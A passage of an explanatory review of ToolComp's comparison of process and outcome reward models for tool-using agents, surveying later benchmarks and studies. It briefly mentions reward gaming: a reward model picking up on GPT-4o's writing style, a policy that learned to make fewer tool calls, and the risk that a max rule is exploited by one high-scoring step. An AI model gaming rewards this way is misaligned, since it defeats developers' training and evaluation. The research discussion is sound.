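The most serious problem is that the ORM wasn't trained on outcomes in the usual sense. Its "incorrect" examples are Llama's original trajectories from runs in which GPT-4o made at least one edit, whether or not their final answers were wrong. If Llama wrote a clumsy search query that GPT-4o edited, the ORM was trained to classify the original trajectory as incorrect even if it reached the right answer, yet the test scored the ORM on finding right answers.

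The researchers could have given the ORM better labels at almost no cost. Four models had agreed on an answer to every training question, so the researchers could have labelled each trajectory by comparing its final answer with that one. They could also have generated many more attempts and labelled them the same way, without paying GPT-4o to check each step. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main advantages of outcome supervision, its cheap labels. Using the same critic to label the data for both reward models does mean that the ORM isn't disadvantaged by a worse judge. But an ORM trained on labels based on final answers could well have closed some of the gap.

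A reward model could also lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o's writing instead of learning what makes a step good, because the rejected text in both training sets comes from Llama, while the preferred text comes partly from GPT-4o. The PRM's training pairs come only from steps that GPT-4o rewrote, so every preferred step contains some of GPT-4o's writing. Adding steps that GPT-4o had accepted unchanged would have given the PRM correct examples in Llama's words. Style alone probably can't explain a result so close to the ceiling, but it could have affected the two kinds of reward model differently.

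The PRM also trained only on steps that followed a history GPT-4o had corrected, whereas in the test it scored attempts with uncorrected mistakes. This mismatch probably hurt the PRM and may be one reason the average, minimum and product did so badly. The ORM, by contrast, trained on uncorrected trajectories.

The researchers appear to have chosen both the PRM version and the aggregation rule by their accuracy on ToolComp itself, though they properly chose learning rates on separate synthetic data. The headline figures come from the best of several PRM set-ups, while the ORM had only one. The winning options led by too much for luck to be the main reason. A bigger concern is that a developer with different questions wouldn't know in advance to aggregate by the maximum, and would lose more than half of the correct answers by choosing another rule.

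The paper's error bars reflect only the variation from randomly drawing 30 attempts from the same 50. They leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 485 questions, which is about ±6 points for the difference between two accuracies treated as independent. Both gaps are larger than that. The uncertainty from training is harder to judge because the paper lists a single random seed and reports no repeated runs.

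### The limits the researchers give

Nath and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and list three limitations. One is that they relied on synthetic data, and they suggest that human data could take tool use beyond the level of GPT-4o, which labelled the training set. Another is that their tools mostly retrieve information and process data, so the results may not carry over to agents that call specialised models, for example to generate images or translate text.

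They also didn't use the reward models for reinforcement learning, in which the policy model trains on the scores. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* proposes a PRM for this purpose, on the grounds that rewarding only the final answer can penalise correct tool calls. The maximum rule would be risky in reinforcement learning because the policy model could learn to produce one very high-scoring step and neglect the others. The policy model can't adapt to the rule when it is only used to rank finished attempts.

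## What happened to the benchmark, and what later studies found

ToolComp has drawn little direct discussion, and its data don't seem to be public yet. Later studies mostly find that judging individual steps can help tool-using models, but none reproduces the large lead over outcome supervision that Nath and colleagues found.

### Publication and release

The January 2025 preprint was posted while still under review. Nath and colleagues later presented a version at a workshop on multi-turn interactions at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The workshop abstract covers 20 models instead of 16 and gives an average accuracy of 55% for "frontier models". It doesn't define that group, so the figure isn't comparable with the original average of 46.64%.

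The workshop abstract leaves out the comparison of PRMs and ORMs, which was a main result in the original abstract. It gives no reason, and the full workshop paper is hard to find, so it's unclear whether the paper still includes the experiment. The Scale Labs page on Nath and colleagues' work still has the original abstract.

The researchers withheld the benchmark to keep its questions out of models' training data. They planned to release it once a model scored above 85% or at the end of 2026, whichever came first. They also promised to publish their evaluation code. As of early December 2026, neither the data nor the code seems to be available, though the deadline for the data is still a few weeks away.

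The 85% condition has had little chance to take effect. The highest published score is 70.14%, on the Enterprise part alone, and Scale AI stopped adding newer models in 2025. Without the questions, nobody else can test whether a current model would pass. Holding the data back protects the questions from leaking, but it also stops outsiders from checking the step labels or repeating the reward-model experiment.

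### Scale AI's next benchmark

Scale AI has released much more of its later benchmark, *MCP-Atlas*, than of ToolComp. It has published 500 of the benchmark's tasks, along with the task format and the software for running them. MCP-Atlas tasks use 220 tools on 36 real servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

*MCP-Atlas* gives partial credit for each required factual claim in a model's final answer. One public task involves the distance between the two most populous US cities, and one of its claims is that these are New York and Los Angeles. A model that names the right cities but gets the distance wrong could earn some credit. This keeps some of the information that a single right-or-wrong grade loses, without anyone having to label steps. Scale AI also uses internal diagnostics to study how models find tools, write requests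 and recover from errors.

Other developers now use MCP-Atlas. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the language model Beam, lists MCP-Atlas scores for seven models, from 63.1 to 84.5. Developers couldn't use ToolComp this way because they didn't have the questions.

### Different ideas of a correct step

Two benchmarks from 2026, AgentProcessBench by Fan and colleagues and ToolPRMBench by Li and colleagues, test much the same skill as ToolComp's step-judging test. Neither paper cites ToolComp. Fan and colleagues describe AgentProcessBench as, to the best of their knowledge, the first human-annotated benchmark of step effectiveness in tool-using trajectories. Li and colleagues describe ToolPRMBench as the first to support step-level evaluation of interactive agents with diverse tools.

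ToolComp had human labels on tool-use steps a year earlier. The claim for AgentProcessBench can still hold in a narrower sense, because its annotators labelled whole runs as the models had produced them, while ToolComp's annotators corrected each mistake before the model continued. The claim for ToolPRMBench is harder to defend, because each of its 984 test cases has a history, a correct action and an incorrect one, which is nearly the same format as ToolComp's pairs.

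AgentProcessBench has a stricter standard than ToolComp's "reasonable action". To get a positive label, a step must be factually correct and clearly advance the task. Correcting an earlier mistake also gets a positive label. The neutral label covers redundant steps and reasonable calls that fail for outside reasons, such as a request to a valid web address that returns an error.

Fan and colleagues also use an error-propagation rule. Once a model makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it counts as incorrect until the model fixes the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If FireFunction-V1 had submitted its wrong projection for Japan, both the calculation and the submission would count as incorrect, even though the submission accurately reports the program's output.

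For each step it tests, ToolPRMBench provides only a preferred action and a rejected one. To make some of these pairs, Li and colleagues had a model follow a reference solution and propose its own action at one point. If the proposal differed from the reference, it became the rejected action. For other pairs, they took a failed run and had a language model find the first mistake and write a correction.

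A different action isn't necessarily worse, so three language models then voted on whether the preferred action was strictly better. People checked some of the cases on which the models disagreed. In a random sample of 100 cases that the models had verified, people agreed with the models on 96.

These choices bring AgentProcessBench closer to what a reward model does when it ranks attempts. A judge must assess each step without seeing a better version, in runs that may already have gone wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but handled the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely labeled too many steps correct and had the most trouble with neutral steps.

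People also disagree about these labels. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing suggestions from language models and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

### Choosing the best attempt

Fan and colleagues also ran the test closest to ToolComp's reward-model experiment. Language models judged eight attempts at each GAIA question and chose one. Outcome selection took the first attempt that the judge expected to succeed. Step selection took the attempt with the highest share of positive steps. A combined rule narrowed the attempts by outcome, then used the steps to choose among those left.

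| Judge | Outcome only (%) | Steps only (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Taking the most common answer got 49.1%, and at least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4% of the questions.

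The combined rule beat outcome selection with every judge, which supports the idea that step judgements add useful information. But step judgements alone beat outcome selection only with the two weaker judges, and did slightly worse with the other three. By contrast, ToolComp's best PRM beat its ORM by 11 to 19 points.

Every score is a multiple of 1/53, so the test probably used only 53 questions. If so, the combined rule's gains over outcome selection range from one to eight questions, and step selection's three losses are by one question each.

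Outcome selection was also a weak baseline. If a judge predicted that several attempts would succeed, the rule took the first. The combined rule could break those ties, but a numerical outcome score, like the one from ToolComp's ORM, might have done so too. In the standard prompt, judges are also asked to label every step before giving the final verdict, so their outcome judgements probably drew on an analysis of the steps.

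When the judges assessed each step independently, without propagating earlier errors, the combined rule's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini. With the standard DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Step labels that carry earlier mistakes forward seem to be more useful for choosing an answer, at least when the judge is good at tracing those mistakes. This makes ToolComp's result more puzzling, because its PRM was trained on labels made on the assumption that all earlier steps were right.

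### A clash over long solutions

The clearest disagreement with ToolComp comes from a study outside tool use, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It compared discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs. Discriminative models output a score directly, as ToolComp's do, while generative models write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

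In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in earlier work. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas, the two were about equal. The generative PRM fell behind, and the generative ORM did best overall. So the advantage of step supervision in mathematics didn't carry over to a broader range of subjects, even on tasks without tools.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to long solutions. If a PRM misjudges 5% of steps at random, about 19% of four-step solutions and 40% of ten-step solutions will contain at least one misjudged step. Under the minimum rule, a single mistaken low score can give a good solution a low score overall. Lee and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions about the errors, that the expected squared error of a PRM's log score grows at least linearly with the number of steps, while an ORM's has a bound that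 doesn't depend on length. In their multi-domain tests, PRMs also did worse relative to ORMs as solutions got longer.

ToolComp showed the opposite pattern, with the PRM's biggest lead on the questions that took the most steps. The aggregation function could explain much of this difference. Lee and colleagues used the minimum and found that the average, the product and the last step's score gave nearly the same results. They don't list the maximum among their functions. In ToolComp, the minimum, average and product also gave similar results, and the PRM lost to the ORM with all three. With the functions that both studies tried, neither found an advantage for PRMs outside mathematics.

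AgentProcessBench offers some support for the ToolComp researchers' explanation of why the minimum failed. About one in eight steps in its successful GAIA runs was incorrect, so a rule that penalizes any bad step would reject many good attempts. PRMs can also learn to ignore recoveries. The PRMs Lee and colleagues tested did particularly badly on math solutions that contained a mistake but reached the right answer, probably because PRM training usually treats everything after the first mistake as wrong.

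How well the maximum rule would work elsewhere depends on the tools. A bad call to one of ToolComp's tools does no lasting damage, but Fan and colleagues point out that other agents can send mistaken emails or delete essential files. The rule would be a poor way to judge those agents' runs because it ignores every step except the best one.

The training labels differ too. Lee and colleagues trained their ORM on whether final answers were right. ToolComp's ORM wasn't trained this way, which made it a worse test of outcome supervision. Noise in the step labels can't easily explain ToolComp's result. Lee and colleagues found that their discriminative PRM was very sensitive to randomly flipped step labels, so errors by GPT-4o should have hurt ToolComp's PRM.

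### PRMs need training on tools

ToolPRMBench tests no ORMs, so it doesn't show whether process or outcome supervision is better. It shows that PRMs trained for other tasks help little with tool use. Four PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49.2% and 52.8%, when random guessing would get 50%. Li and colleagues also trained three PRMs on part of their own data, starting from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that scored 49.4% without this training. The new PRMs averaged 57.1%, 63.2% and 78.6%.

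The best of the three used reinforcement learning and beat every commercial model. The strongest commercial model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 75.1%. The lead comes entirely from the cases based on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the trained PRM scored 86.4% and the commercial models scored between 40.8% and 45.9%. On the other three sources, Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged about 85% and the trained PRM 76%.

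It's strange that strong models did worse than guessing, especially since GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had both helped verify the labels. A model may be more likely to approve a proposed label than to choose the same action on its own. Either way, the Berkeley cases need a closer look before anyone relies on the overall ranking.

The training method also mattered. On the two sources held out of training, the simplest supervised PRM did worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B, while the PRM trained with reinforcement learning did better. ToolComp's PRM also used supervised training, and its test questions came from much the same process as its training questions, so its results may not carry over to unfamiliar tools.

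Li and colleagues then used several models to choose the best of eight attempts on two of the source benchmarks. Models with higher ToolPRMBench scores produced larger gains, and those scoring below 50% often made the results worse. ToolComp has no equivalent check of whether its scores predict such gains.

### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, presented at ICLR 2026, includes one of the more direct tests of what step rewards add in reinforcement learning. It doesn't cite ToolComp either.

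DeepSeek-R1 produced the training labels by reading complete runs and giving each tool call two binary scores, one for whether the call was necessary and one for whether the model had made it properly. A call counted as good only if it passed both, which is a stricter standard than ToolComp's "reasonable".

During reinforcement learning, the policy model received a reward for a correct final answer plus a small one for each tool call:

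reward for a tool call = α × the reward model's score for that call

The researchers set α to 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for GRPO, two common training algorithms. The table shows average accuracy on seven search benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Task and model | Algorithm | Answer reward only (%) | With tool-call rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 32.75 | 34.93 |
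| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 42.33 | 43.49 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 37.94 | 39.95 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 46.90 | 48.62 |
| Maths with Python, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PPO | 41.47 | 43.49 |
| Maths with Python, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 43.18 | 45.42 |
| Maths with Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | 51.76 | 53.35 |
| Maths with Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 52.19 | 53.70 |

The gains are consistent but modest, at 1.2 to 2.2 points, and some depend heavily on one benchmark. About two thirds of the largest gain comes from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems.

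The researchers also tried an ORM that scored whole trajectories. In the search task with the 3B model and PPO, it did worse than the answer reward alone. Like ToolComp, this result favours step scores over a trajectory score. But the answer reward came from checking against a known answer, so an ORM had little to add except noise. The experiment shows that step rewards can supplement a reliable outcome signal, but it doesn't show that they can replace one.

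The same reward model could also pick the best of several attempts, which worked better than taking the most common answer. It ranked attempts by the product of their scores, the rule that performed worst in ToolComp. The rule probably did better here partly because the product included a separate score for whether the final answer was correct.

Training on step scores can go wrong. When the researchers normalised all the tool-call rewards in a group together, the model learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones. Normalising the rewards separately for each turn gave an accuracy of 42.47%, compared with 41.18%.

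Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, define a good step by where it leads. Their model estimates the value of a possible tool call a in a situation s before the call runs:

V(s, a) = Pr(the task succeeds | s, a)

The model's training data come from past runs, a simulator and a language model's comparisons of alternative calls. The labels estimate eventual success, so they combine the detail of process supervision with information about outcomes. Unlike ToolComp's best PRM, the model can't use a call's result, but it can steer an agent away from a bad call before the call does any harm.

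The researchers used these estimates both to choose tool calls and to reward the policy model. Across three benchmarks and two policy models, the average success rate was 49.70%, as judged by GPT-4o. It fell to 44.37% without the step-based reward and to 43.68% when the estimates weren't used to choose calls during training.

Other step rewards did much worse in the same tests. AgentPRM, an existing method that trains agents with a process reward model, had a lower success rate than plain ReAct prompting in five of the six settings and beat it by about two points in the other.
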